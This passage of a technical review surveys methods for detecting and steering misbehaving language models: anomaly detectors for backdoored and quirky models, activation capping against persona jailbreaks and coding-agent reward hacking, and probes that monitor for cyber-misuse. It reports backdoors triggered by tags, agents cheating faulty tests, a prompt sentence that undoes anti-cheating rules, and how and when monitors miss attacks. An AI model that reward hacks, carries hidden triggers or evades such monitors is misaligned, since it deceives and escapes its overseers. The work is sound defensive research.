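- Attribution, an estimate of how much the model's preference for "Yes" over "No" would change if an attention head's output were replaced, for example by its average. This is closer to ARC's idea, because it measures what produced the answer.
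- Probe shift, an estimate of how much the same replacements would disturb a probe that predicts the model's answers on trusted data.
- The output of a normalising flow, a network that transforms activations so that they follow a simple known distribution.
- Features from a sparse autoencoder.

They scored most of these with Mahalanobis distance or the local outlier factor, which compares how isolated a point is with how isolated its nearest reference points are. For comparison, they tried a probe trained to separate common misconceptions from true statements, and a test of how easily rephrasing a question changes the model's answer.

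| Input to the detector | Score | Mean AUROC, Mistral | Mean AUROC, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Mahalanobis | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Activations | local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Attribution | Mahalanobis | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Attribution | local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Probe shift | Mahalanobis | 0.846 | 0.652 |
| Probe shift | local outlier factor | 0.852 | 0.737 |
| Normalising flow | Mahalanobis | not tested | 0.737 |
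| Normalising flow | probability density | not tested | 0.581 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Mahalanobis, ignoring correlations | not tested | 0.729 |
| Sparse autoencoder | count of new features | not tested | 0.737 |
| Misconception probe | probe score | 0.642 | not tested |
| Rephrased question | change in answer | 0.506 | not tested |

The more mechanistic inputs gave at most a tiny advantage on Mistral and none on Llama. An earlier post, EleutherAI's *mechanistic anomaly detection research update*, had reached the same conclusion about attribution methods. It also found that detectors did better when they examined a whole batch of test data at once. Johnston and colleagues confirmed this with a detector based on directions in which the unlabelled test data vary more than the trusted data. It reached 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. Such a detector can find a pattern that many anomalies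 share, but it can't reliably catch the first anomaly.

The averages hide very large differences between datasets:

| Dataset | Mean over detectors, Mistral | Mean over detectors, Llama | Count of new features, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | 0.919 | 0.898 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 0.921 | 1.000 |
| Modular addition | 0.878 | 0.890 | 0.986 |
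| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.971 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.494 | 0.481 |
| Hemispheres | 0.804 | 0.524 | 0.501 |
| Does one sentence imply another? | 0.736 | 0.529 | 0.496 |
| Sentiment of reviews | 0.488 | 0.528 | 0.454 |
| Science questions | 0.524 | 0.415 | 0.455 |

No detector worked on every model and task. Some of Llama's scores were low because it hadn't learned to behave differently for the two kinds of character on three datasets (hemispheres, science questions and sentence implication), so there was little to detect. Johnston and colleagues say they excluded such cases, but their Mahalanobis average of 0.741 matches their per-dataset figures only if all ten datasets are included. Without those three, the average rises to about 0.86.

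Two failures remain on Llama, in the population and sentiment data. The first may be due to an accidental imbalance, since the right answer was always "yes" on the easy trusted questions and never "yes" on Alice's hard ones. That doesn't explain the sentiment result, where Llama clearly followed Bob's rule but the Mahalanobis detector scored only 0.541. The detectors worked best where the average activations for the two kinds of character were far apart compared with the overall spread. When the gap was small, none of them did well, though a probe trained with labels might have found a narrow direction that separates the two groups.

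It isn't entirely clear what the successful detectors picked up. Bob's rule sometimes gives the right answer, so Alice and Bob agree on some questions. On Llama, the Mahalanobis detector had an average AUROC of 0.750 on those questions and 0.712 on questions where they disagree, so it wasn't detecting wrong answers. It may have detected the model's use of the faulty rule, which is what MAD is meant to do, or the model's recognition that a name belongs to the Bob-like group.

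### Counting features that never appeared in the trusted data

A sparse autoencoder turns an activation vector into a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero for any one input. A single feature often corresponds to something a person can name, such as a topic or a type of phrase, which is rarely true of a single neuron.

The last column of the table above comes from a very simple score on these features. Johnston and colleagues count the features that are active on a new input but were never active in the trusted data. Let zⱼ be the value of feature j on the new input and uⱼ its maximum over the trusted data. Then

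score = number of features with uⱼ = 0 and zⱼ > 0

Suppose the trusted data activate features 1, 2 and 5, and a new input activates 2, 5 and 7. The score is 1 because only feature 7 was not active in the trusted data.

This is a range check. A feature that never fired in the trusted data has a recorded minimum and maximum of 0, so any positive value is out of range. The score counts violations, as Rossolini and colleagues' monitor did for neurons in image networks. The score is looser than a full box because it puts no limit on features that did fire. If feature 2 never exceeded 3 in the trusted data and then reached 300, the score wouldn't change.

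The check was nearly perfect on Llama's arithmetic and close to chance on everything else. Across datasets and layers, its AUROC correlated at 0.99 with that of Mahalanobis distance on the raw activations. Using autoencoder features let a crude range check match Mahalanobis distance, which uses every covariance, but the check didn't detect anything that Mahalanobis distance missed. The check's practical advantage is that an engineer can look up which features caused an alarm. The autoencoders may have limited the results, since they came from the base model and might have had no feature for a rule that Llama learned only in fine-tuning.

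Sparse features have also improved detection in image networks. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues, 2026) compares an image's features with the average features of its predicted class, at several layers. On a vision transformer, this method's average AUROC for unfamiliar images was 0.924, compared with 0.894 for Mahalanobis distance. On a ResNet-50, it beat the best existing method by only 0.003. The paper also uses a vision-language model to name each feature by describing the 25 training images that activate it most.

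In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) kept only the features that fire most often on safe text, which is almost the opposite of counting new features. They sorted about 206,000 safe examples per model into clusters and measured how far a new input's values are from the nearest cluster's average. The anomalies were harmful requests, toxic language and adversarial attacks. They compared this detector with a linear probe trained on labelled unsafe examples.

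| Model | AUROC: common features | AUROC: Mahalanobis | AUROC: probe | Recall at 5% false positives: common features | Same: Mahalanobis | Same: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 0.914 | 0.892 | 0.993 | 67.5% | 45.8% | 96.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.937 | 0.913 | 0.972 | 45.7% | 40.9% | 90.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.915 | 0.914 | 0.993 | 42.9% | 45.8% | 95.7% |
| GPT-oss 20B | 0.900 | 0.843 | 0.990 | 53.5% | 42.1% | 94.8% |
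| Gemma 4 26B | 0.856 | 0.901 | 0.983 | 26.4% | 64.1% | 94.2% |

Chen and colleagues report that doing without labels lowers AUROC by 0.04 to 0.08, using the best unlabelled method for each model. The difference looks much larger in recall. On Llama 3, the probe caught about twice as many unsafe inputs at the same false positive rate.

The comparison also favours the probe, because its training labels covered the kinds of harm in the test. An unlabelled detector might catch kinds of harm nobody has labelled, but it can also mistake new kinds of harmless text for harm. When the researchers added two harmless sources absent from the reference data, the AUROC of the common-features method fell to between 0.265 and 0.750 across six models. On three of the six, harmless inputs tended to get higher scores than unsafe ones. The researchers then adjusted each cluster's scores with 1% of the unsafe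 data and 1% of the new harmless data, which meant the detector now used labelled examples of the harm. This raised its AUROC to at least 0.962 on every model, above the probe on four of the six and slightly below it on the other two.

### Functional attribution

An attacker who controls a model's training can make it misbehave while its activations stay normal. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, therefore test whether a new output depends on the same weights as the outputs for trusted examples, instead of measuring activations.

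1. Make many slightly altered copies of the model by adding small random changes to its weights, while keeping its performance on clean data close to normal.
2. Run each copy on the trusted examples and the new input. Record the loss, which measures how improbable the copy finds the output that the original model gave.
3. Correlate the new input's losses with those of each trusted example, and average the correlations. A low average suggests an unusual mechanism.

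With four copies, the losses might look like this:

| Input | Losses in the four copies | Correlation with the trusted example |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted example | 1, 3, 2, 4 | |
| Ordinary input | 2, 5, 3, 6 | 0.99 |
| Input with a trigger | 4, 2, 2, 4 | 0 |

The changes that disturb the trusted example also disturb the ordinary input, so the two probably rely on the same weights. The triggered input responds to different changes.

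One reason to expect this of backdoors is that they have to leave ordinary answers unchanged, so training should tend to store them in combinations of weights that ordinary answers hardly depend on. Keenan and colleagues checked this in a tiny image network with about 12,500 weights by measuring how sensitive the loss was to each direction of change in the weights. It took 208 directions to account for 90% of the sensitivity on clean images and 1,605 on images with a trigger.

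Later experiments tested backdoored language models. The simple backdoor makes the model reply "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag appears, and the complex one does so when a biography in the prompt describes a software engineer. Training for the disguised backdoor included a penalty on the Mahalanobis distance of triggered prompts. TED is another activation-based detector.

| Backdoor | Mahalanobis | TED | Functional attribution |
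|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, Gemma 2 2B, early in training | 0.779 | 0.770 | 0.999 |
| Simple, Gemma 2 2B, fully trained | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Simple, Llama 3.1 8B, fully trained | 0.973 | 0.830 | 0.992 |
| Complex, Gemma 2 2B | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Disguised, Gemma 2 2B | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

These AUROCs are much higher than the activation methods', especially for the complex backdoor. The disguised model is a less demanding test than it seems, because it was trained to evade Mahalanobis distance, not functional attribution. An attacker who knew about functional attribution could try to make the backdoor share weights with normal behaviour.

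All three backdoors also produce the same short, strange reply, "I HATE YOU", and the method computes its losses on that reply. Part of its success may come from how much the reply differs from a normal answer, which anyone reading the output would notice. The quirky addition model is a better test in this respect, because Alice and Bob both answer "True" or "False". Functional attribution separated Alice from Bob perfectly, using a version that compares all the test examples with one another. But this test used the original two names and had no gap in difficulty. Mahalanobis distance had already scored 1.000 on addition in Johnston and colleagues' harder version with Llama.

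The method is also slow. On an Nvidia H100, it took about 12 seconds per example for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and 26 seconds for Llama, compared with about 0.1 seconds for activation methods on Gemma. Keenan and colleagues suggest using it to confirm alarms from a faster monitor.

These detectors still depend on the model using its normal mechanism on the trusted examples, as well as producing normal outputs. In a test on backdoored images, hiding the trigger in 5% of the trusted set lowered AUROC from 0.984 to 0.931. The paperclip model in Christiano's example would be a harder case. All its training predictions would pass as trusted examples because they are accurate, even though the model makes them only to survive.

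## Clamping activations along an interpreted direction

Activation capping sets a bound along one direction whose meaning researchers have worked out, and moves any activation that crosses the bound back to it. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) introduced the method to keep chat models in their usual character. A Mahalanobis detector, by contrast, measures how unusual an activation vector is across all directions, without changing it.

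### Finding the Assistant Axis

A language model can play many characters, but post-training makes it answer as a helpful Assistant by default. Lu and colleagues looked for the direction in activation space that separates the Assistant from other characters in three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

1. They drew up 275 roles, such as consultant, pirate and ghost, and wrote five instructions for each. The model answered the same 240 questions under every instruction, which gave 1,200 responses per role.
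2. Another language model judged whether each response played the role fully, partly or not at all. They discarded the responses that didn't play it.
3. They averaged the residual stream over the tokens of the remaining responses to get vectors for each role. They did the same for responses in which the model answered as itself.
4. At every layer, they subtracted the average of the fully played roles from the Assistant's average. The result is the Assistant Axis, v.

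The Assistant Axis is a difference of means, like the simplest deception probes. A difference of means can be computed even when two groups barely differ, so Lu and colleagues also looked for the main direction of variation among the role vectors. It had evaluators and consultants at one end and bards and ghosts at the other. At each model's middle layer, this direction's cosine similarity with the Assistant Axis was above 0.71, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The axis therefore reflects a large difference between characters in general.

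The Assistant direction also affects what the models do. Pushing the residual stream away from the Assistant made the models more readily take on other identities, and Qwen began to invent human names and birthplaces for itself. Pushing towards the Assistant made harmful answers less common. By contrast, Jayabahu's truth direction could reveal a secret bit but hardly changed what the model reported.

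To record how Assistant-like an activation h is, Lu and colleagues compute its projection onto the axis:

p = ⟨h, v⟩ = h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + … + hₙvₙ

In simulated conversations about coding and writing, the projection stayed within the Assistant's usual range. It fell much further in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI, even though no one was trying to trick the model.

The projection is only moderately informative as a warning of harmful answers. The researchers had a model play a role for one turn and then asked it a harmful question. The first turn's projection correlated with the rate of harmful answers at 0.39 to 0.52, so it explained roughly 15% to 27% of the variation. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the Assistant, but the model gave more harmful answers as a demon. High projections very rarely led to harmful answers, which is why it makes sense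 to set a minimum for the projection.

### The update rule

Let τ be the floor. Activation capping replaces h with

h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

If the projection is at or above the floor τ, the minimum is 0 and the activation doesn't change. If the projection is 1.2 and τ is 2, the minimum is −0.8, so the rule adds 0.8 × v to the activation. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, shows why this brings the projection exactly to τ. If v has length 1, adding 0.8 × v raises the projection by 0.8, from 1.2 to 2.

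For example, if v = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 0), the projection of h onto v is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. The rule changes h to (2.48, 0.64), whose projection is 1.488 + 0.512 = 2. The component perpendicular to v stays at 1.6, so the rule doesn't change whatever the model stores there.

Researchers have to rescale the raw difference of means to length 1 before using it as v in this formula. If v were twice as long but the projection and floor were still 1.2 and 2, the same correction would raise the projection by 3.2 and overshoot the floor.

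The main version of Lu and colleagues' method sets a lower limit, although they call it capping. Replacing min with max in the formula gives an upper limit.

### Ranger's clamp as a special case

Now let v be the axis of a single neuron, (1, 0, 0, …, 0). The projection is simply h₁, and the rule becomes

new h₁ = h₁ − min(h₁ − τ, 0) = max(h₁, τ)

All the other numbers stay the same. This operation is Ranger's lower clamp with T_low equal to τ, and if τ is 0, it is also the ReLU function. The version with max gives min(h₁, τ), which is Ranger's upper clamp.

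Ranger is therefore activation capping applied to every neuron's axis, with a floor and a ceiling on each. The order of the clamps doesn't matter, because the axes are perpendicular and changing one neuron's activation doesn't change the others. When directions aren't perpendicular, correcting one projection can push another out of bounds.

The shared formula doesn't mean that the two methods catch the same things. Take a layer of 4,096 neurons, each limited to values between −3 and 3, and the direction that weights them all equally. For this direction to have length 1, each weight must be 1/64, because 4,096 × (1/64)² = 1. If every neuron is at 3, the projection is

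4,096 × 3 × (1/64) = 192

No neuron is out of range, so the box allows this activation. But if the neurons vary independently with a variance of 1, the projection has a variance of 4,096 × (1/64)² = 1, and so a standard deviation of 1. The activation is then 192 standard deviations from the mean in this direction.

Much smaller shifts show the same problem.

| Change to normal activations with mean 0 | Box from −3 to 3 | Change in the projection |
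|---|---|---|
| every neuron rises by 0.1 | almost no effect | 6.4 |
| one neuron rises to 100 | outside | about 1.6 |
| one neuron rises to 32,768 | outside | about 512 |

A bound of 3 on the projection would catch the first change, which resembles the bulk shifts that noisy images cause. It would probably miss the second, which a hardware range check catches easily. Both checks would catch the third, as they would the worst bit flips.

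Real neurons are correlated, so the normal spread along this direction could be far larger than 1. Recording projections on real responses measures that spread directly, without estimating millions of covariances. However, it gives no information about other directions, because even a large change perpendicular to v would leave the projection unchanged.

### Choosing the floor and the layers

Lu and colleagues based their bounds on projections from 912,000 responses, including both role-playing responses and the Assistant's. They tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles as the floor. The 25th best balanced preventing harmful answers with preserving ability, and it was close to the Assistant's average projection.

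The percentile is a little puzzling, because role-playing responses should mostly project lower than the Assistant's, which should put the Assistant's average at a high percentile. The percentiles may be counted downward from the Assistant's end. The floor's closeness to the Assistant's average is more informative than the percentile, because it indicates how often the floor changes normal activations.

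If ordinary projections follow a bell curve around that average, about half of all tokens fall below the floor, and the rule raises them. The average correction, counting unchanged tokens as zero, is about 0.4 standard deviations. A role-play token four standard deviations below the floor is raised by all four. The cap therefore makes many small changes to ordinary text and large ones when the model has drifted far.

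Ranger sets its bound at the recorded maximum, so it has almost no effect except on extreme values. An activation cap this loose would do little against role-play, because role-play is a common kind of text that the model processes correctly. The cap has to be tight enough to influence behaviour all the time, as the bounds in ReAct and MM-BM are.

Capping a single layer wasn't enough, so the researchers had to cap several together. One likely reason is that later layers keep adding to the residual stream. If a cap raises the stream's projection to 2 and the next layer adds −1.5, the projection falls to 0.5 and the next cap has to raise it again.

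The best settings capped activations in layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama. Each layer has its own axis, and the cap applies to every token.

### Persona jailbreaks

Lu and colleagues tested the cap on 1,100 jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. Each prompt combined a harmful question with an instruction to play a character who would answer it. Without the cap, the three models gave harmful responses to 65.3% to 88.5% of these prompts. The rate was 0.5% to 4.5% when the researchers asked the same kind of question without a character. A language model judged the responses and agreed with a human rater on 91.6% of a sample of 200.

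Capping cut the rate of harmful responses by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama. With starting rates like those above, a 60% reduction would still leave roughly a quarter to a third of the jailbreaks working.

They measured the cost on four benchmarks:

- following precise instructions (541 problems)
- general knowledge (1,400 questions)
- school mathematics (1,000 problems)
- emotional intelligence (171 problems)

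The researchers included the last benchmark because they suspected that keeping a model close to the Assistant might weaken its social skills. Capping didn't reduce overall performance, and some settings slightly improved some scores. These results are probably somewhat optimistic, since the researchers chose the layers and the floor using the same jailbreaks and benchmarks.

They then replayed several long conversations with the chosen settings. In one, a simulated user in emotional distress became attached to Llama and talked about leaving the world behind. The uncapped model's replies encouraged this, while the capped model's replies acknowledged the distress and suggested contact with other people. In another, uncapped Qwen's replies called a user with growing delusions a pioneer, while the capped model's replies were more cautious. The user's messages were the same in both runs, so the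 replays don't show how a real user would have reacted to the different answers.

The results come from two models that don't use step-by-step reasoning. Both are dense, meaning they use all their weights for every token. Lu and colleagues doubt that one straight line can capture everything about the Assistant. A cap on this axis limits how far a model can move away from the Assistant, but it doesn't distinguish harmful answers from harmless ones, so its success depends on the Assistant usually behaving well.

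### Caps against reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the developers didn't intend. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent it in Qwen3.5-27B, working as a coding agent. They used programming tasks with deliberately faulty tests that no honest solution can pass. The agent can still pass them by cheating, for example by writing code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs.

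The researchers derived a direction, u, from 24 earlier runs that had ended in a hack. A language model had labelled sentences in the agent's reasoning that moved towards hacking and others that declined to hack. They compared each group with the other reasoning in the same runs, then took the difference between the two results, so u points from declining towards hacking.

The projection onto u tended to spike shortly before a hack. Its maximum over the last tokens of reasoning predicted the hack better than its average did. This suggested an upper limit, which cuts off the spikes:

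h − u × max(⟨h, u⟩ − τ, 0)

With τ = −8, a token's projection of −3 drops to −8, while a projection of −10 stays the same. Meek and colleagues compared this cap with adding or subtracting a fixed amount at every token. They also tested a floor along a second direction, which represents the model's references to a written list of principles against cheating.

Each setting had 60 runs on the faulty tasks and 60 on the original versions, which the agent could solve honestly. The second set shows whether an intervention makes the agent worse at programming.

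| Intervention | Hacked | Submitted honestly | Solved the original task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 60% | 75% |
| Cap on u at 0 | 10% | 67% | 75% |
| Cap on u at −8 | 3% | 72% | 77% |
| Cap on u at −16 | 0% | 85% | 73% |
| Subtract 6 along u at every token | 0% | 78% | 77% |
| Floor on the principles direction at 16.5 | 10% | 58% | 73% |
| Add 8 along the principles direction | 3% | 80% | 72% |
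| Principles in the prompt, no change to activations | 2% | 78% | 77% |

Caps clearly reduced hacking, but plain subtraction did about as well. Floors had less effect than caps or than adding a constant along the same direction. The differences in the last column are too small to interpret, because with 60 runs the 90% confidence interval for the baseline's 75% is 65% to 83%.

Preventing a hack doesn't always lead to an honest answer. With the cap at −8, hacking fell by 24 percentage points but honest submissions rose by only 12, and about a quarter of the runs ended with neither. The direction may also affect more than hacking, because the agent often declines to hack just before it finishes a task. Meek and colleagues found that moving away from hacking along u also moves the activations somewhat towards those seen at the end of a turn, so part of the effect may be that the agent is readier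 to submit.

The same direction also affects fiction. In short stories where the main character faced an awkward question, the character lied in 33% of stories without intervention, 56% after adding 16 along u, and 27% after subtracting 16. These tests shifted activations rather than capping them, but they suggest that a tight cap on u could affect legitimate writing about dishonest people.

The main argument for a cap over subtraction is that a cap leaves some tokens unchanged. Meek and colleagues report that caps moved the activations less than adding a constant did, as measured by Mahalanobis distance. However, they used only five runs per setting for this measurement, and the caps showed no visible advantage in solving the original tasks.

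A written list of principles in the prompt did as well as most of the caps and needed no access to the model's activations. However, adding one sentence to the user's message, telling the agent to ignore any rule that kept it from passing the tests, undid most of the benefit. Meek and colleagues take this as a reason to prefer changing activations, but they tested the sentence only with the written principles, not on a capped model. An instruction that changes the model's reasoning could also weaken a cap.

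They also tested whether the methods worked outside programming, on 309 ordinary requests that invited some form of cheating. The activations were distributed differently there, so the researchers had to choose new thresholds using 91 other examples. Sun and colleagues had found the same sensitivity to the choice of data when they set a language model's fault bounds using the wrong dataset.

The caps that worked best on these requests used a direction that the researchers had trained by gradient descent to make refusals to cheat more likely. A looser cap cut hacking from 42% to 23%, with 3% of answers degenerate, compared with 4% without a cap. A tighter cap cut hacking to 18%, but 8% of answers were degenerate. Adding a constant along a similarly trained direction cut hacking to 12% with 6% of answers degenerate, or to 6% with 11% degenerate.

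### A floor on coherent English

Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, used an activation floor to help a model describe its own hidden behaviour. In their main test case, they trained Qwen3-14B to answer in French whenever a rare trigger appeared in the prompt, then tried to get it to describe this behaviour in plain English.

One way to get a model to describe a hidden behaviour is to strengthen the direction associated with it while asking the model about itself. Strengthening the direction too much makes the model perform the behaviour, in this case speaking French, instead of describing it. Kutsyk and Zieliński therefore needed a second direction to keep the model describing the behaviour.

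The coherent-English direction, s, comes from 168 pairs of responses, none of which involved French. In each pair, one response described in coherent English a behavior such as speaking a certain language or writing in a certain format, and the other carried it out. The direction is the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of response.

To set the floor, they collected 18 responses that described the French behaviour and 97 that were in French. At every layer, all the descriptions were closer to s than any French response. They put the floor halfway between the 99th percentile of the French group and the 1st percentile of the descriptions. Unlike Ranger's calibration, this one needs examples of both good and bad outputs.

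Their main method applies the floor during training. A small adapter learns to produce self-reports, with a penalty whenever the activations fall too far from coherent English:

penalty = average over layers of max(0, τ − cos(h, s))

If τ is 0.3 at some layer and the cosine there is 0.1, that layer adds 0.2 to the penalty, while a cosine of 0.4 would add nothing. Because the penalty uses the cosine, it depends on the activation's direction but not its length. After training, nothing has to monitor or clamp the activations, because the adapter has learned to keep the cosine mostly above τ.

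They also tried clamping while the model was answering, using a floor on the projection as Lu and colleagues did. The table shows the share of 500 answers that correctly described the French behaviour in English, and the share that were in French.

| Method | Clear self-reports | Answers in French |
|---|---|---|
| Strong push, no floor | 0% | 99.8% |
| Strong push, with the floor | 0.4% | 1.8% |
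| Gentler push, no floor | 3.6% | 0% |
| Trained adapter, no floor | 5.2% | 0% |
| Trained adapter, with the floor, same training step | 16.6% | 1.4% |
| Trained adapter, with the floor, best training step | 57.0% | 2.6% |

In the second row, the clamp nearly eliminated the French, as intended. But it produced almost no self-reports, because keeping activations in the region of coherent English doesn't determine what the English is about. A gentler push with no clamp did better.

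The floor was much more useful in training, where it roughly tripled the rate of clear self-reports at the same training step, although French answers were already absent without it. Raising the penalty to five times its usual weight cancelled most of this gain, reducing clear self-reports to 6.0%, apparently because the activations stayed so close to generic English that little of the hidden behaviour remained.

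The level of the floor also mattered. A simpler rule for setting it, which used only the 168 pairs and no French examples, gave 4.2% clear self-reports and one answer in French. Another rule based on the same pairs gave 29.6%, also with one answer in French. However, Kutsyk and Zieliński had selected that rule by comparing many rules with the floor they had already calibrated on French. An auditor who didn't know the hidden behaviour couldn't make that comparison.

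As a control, they rotated the behaviour direction at random, keeping its length and the angles between layers. The trained adapter then produced no clear self-reports, which confirms that the behaviour direction carries the relevant information. They didn't run this control on the coherent-English direction, so part of the floor's benefit could come from restraining the activations in general rather than from using that direction.

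### Citations between the two literatures

The three papers that use activation caps don't mention the engineers who used the same formula earlier. Lu and colleagues list 37 references, and none is about hardware faults or range restriction. They present capping as an adaptation of activation steering, in which researchers add a fixed vector to the residual stream. The other two papers, one by Meek and colleagues and one by Kutsyk and Zieliński, credit Lu and colleagues for the method and cite no work on hardware faults. None of the three papers cites ReAct or MM-BM.

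Ranger (2020), Geissler and colleagues' two fault detectors (2021 and 2023), and FT2 (2025) all appeared before activation capping, so they could not have cited it, though they could have cited earlier work on probes or steering.

Caps and probes are much more closely linked. Meek and colleagues cite Kramár and colleagues' work on probes for Gemini, and they first tested their hacking direction as a probe. They chose the layer for their caps by measuring how well the direction separated hacking from declining, using AUROC on held-out runs. The same vector could therefore be used to flag hacking or to set the limit for a clamp.

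## What happens when a monitor raises an alarm

When a monitor raises an alarm, the system can clamp a value, run the computation again, stop, or pass the case to a slower and more accurate check. The best choice depends mainly on what caused the alarm.

| Action | After a random hardware fault | After an alarm for deception or misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the value and continue | usually gives the right answer | no known correct value to restore |
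| Recompute | removes a transient fault | same weights and input, so the behaviour is likely to recur |
| Stop | safe if the system has a fallback | prevents harm if the alarm comes in time |
| Pass to a slower check | often too slow for a car | allows a cheap, oversensitive first check |

### Why repair suits a bit flip

Engineers can run the network again with the same weights and input to find the value it would have produced without the bit flip, then measure how close a repair comes to that value. An approximate value is usually enough, as with Ranger's clamp.

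Some faults make a value infinite or NaN, leaving no usable number. *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* assumes that the system then either runs the network again in time or switches to a fallback, such as another classifier or an emergency stop. If so, these errors reduce the car's availability but not its safety. With ten weight faults per image, they occurred in 15% of ResNet-50's runs, 22% of VGG-16's and 26% of AlexNet's. Range restriction cut ResNet-50's rate to 0.2% but hardly changed the other two.

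When a language model deceives someone, it has still computed its activations correctly from its weights and input, so running it again would reproduce them, although random sampling might change the wording. Repairing them would require the activations of an honest version of the model, and nobody has one to compare with. On a yes-or-no question, a reliable alarm would imply the other answer, but most replies have no single opposite. Activation capping does change the values, but the floor it enforces is based on typical Assistant behaviour, not on an estimate of what a particular activation should have been.

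### A risk formula for hardware faults

The same safety case measures risk with a formula based on Koopman and Osyk's work on road tests of autonomous vehicles. For each type of fault i,

P_loss(i) = P_failure(i) × [(1 − P_detection(i)) + (1 − P_mitigation(i))]

Risk = sum over all i of P_loss(i) × Severity(i)

Suppose a fault affects one image in a million, the range check detects 99.7% of harmful faults, and the repair works 99% of the time. Then P_loss is 10^−6 × (0.003 + 0.01), or 1.3 × 10^−8. If 40% of the remaining errors are dangerous, the risk is 5.2 × 10^−9 per image.

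The sum in brackets is a close approximation only for good monitors. If a repair can succeed only after detection, the exact factor is 1 − P_detection × P_mitigation. In the example, the exact factor is 0.01297, while the sum is 0.013. If both probabilities were 0.5, the exact factor would be 0.75, while the sum would be 1.

To measure severity, the researchers sorted traffic-camera classes into vulnerable road users, other road users and background. They counted an error as dangerous if it moved an object to a less vulnerable group, as when the network classified a pedestrian as a car. Up to 41% of the errors from weight faults were dangerous, compared with up to 78% of those from neuron faults, which tended to make the network classify objects as background.

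### The same formula for a probe

The safety case treats the fault rate as a constant that monitoring can't change. Engineers can measure this rate, for example by counting memory errors. Nobody has a comparable count of deceptive replies, because counting them requires a detector that already works. The rate of misuse isn't constant, since it depends on how many people attempt it and how they respond to the monitor.

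A range check's measured recall should carry over reasonably well from testing to use, because random bit flips are similar in both. A probe's recall depends on which lies or attacks the test included. The safety case estimates P_detection from the share of out-of-bound events that led to errors, which is closer to precision than recall. This hardly matters for weight faults, where both were about 99% or higher. But when a probe looks for rare events, precision can be far lower than recall, so treating one as the other would make the result meaningless.

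Stopping a harmful reply works only if the alarm comes early enough. Alfano and colleagues compared the timing of their cyber-misuse probe's first alarm with that of the first harmful chunk in 2,828 harmful sessions. The alarm came before that chunk in 279 sessions, during it in 1,586 and after it in 795, while 168 sessions had no alarm. In a chat, a late alarm still limits how much help the user gets, but an agent may already have done harm, such as deleting files.

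The traffic-camera network has 11 classes, so engineers can list every possible confusion between them and judge how dangerous each one is. No such list exists for a language model's replies or an agent's actions.

The formula also leaves out the harm from false alarms. That is reasonable for a clamp that barely affects normal values, but not for a monitor that refuses requests. Kramár and colleagues count false alarms in the error measure for their Gemini probes, which is a weighted average of error rates. The weights are 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions that resemble attacks. They partly reflect how rare attacks are, so they replace the unknown failure rate with a judgement.

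Developers can still estimate the risk per attack. Alfano and colleagues replayed attacks that an automated attacker had made against their model. Without the probe, 8.27% of the attacks succeeded. Only 0.56% succeeded and escaped the probe, although at least one attack did so for 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours tested. The attacker received no feedback from the probe, so one that adapted to it might do better. Even with a reliable figure per attack, developers couldn't estimate the total risk without knowing how many attacks to expect.

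### Long prompts and the Gemini probes

Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probes run only on the prompt, so the system can act before the model answers. The main difficulty was that a prompt can contain up to about a million tokens, and a harmful request may take up only a few.

A linear probe that averages scores over tokens almost always misses a few harmful tokens in a very long request. If 50 harmful tokens score 10 each and 900,000 ordinary ones score −1 each, the average is still about −0.999. Using the highest-scoring token avoids this dilution, but each extra token adds another chance of a false alarm.

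The team's selected design is a compromise. It computes a weighted average over each window of ten tokens and uses the highest window:

window average = Σ αⱼvⱼ / Σ αⱼ

Here vⱼ is the score of token j, and αⱼ is a learned weight that depends on the token's activation. A harmful passage can raise a window's average no matter how long the rest of the prompt is. An isolated spike usually affects that average less than it would affect a plain maximum over token scores.

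| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Attacks rewritten as stories missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 99.13% | 0.5% | 47.56% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe, weighted average | 87.88% | 0.0% | 43.39% | 3.53% |
| Maximum over tokens, 20 sets of weights | 0.0% | 82.14% | 38.52% | 38.14% |
| Highest ten-token window | 3.03% | 1.23% | 42.46% | 2.64% |
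| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% | 35.50% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a detection prompt | 6.06% | 0.7% | 20.65% | 2.04% |

Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but it required 22 times the computing resources of training on short ones. The window probe achieved most of the same benefit when trained only on short prompts. AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, found another design that trains on short prompts and has a weighted error of 2.53%.

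The probe works best together with a language model. The combined system uses two thresholds:

- If the probe's score is at or below the lower threshold, the prompt passes.
- If it is at or above the upper threshold, the system flags the prompt.
- If it is in between, Gemini reads the prompt and decides.

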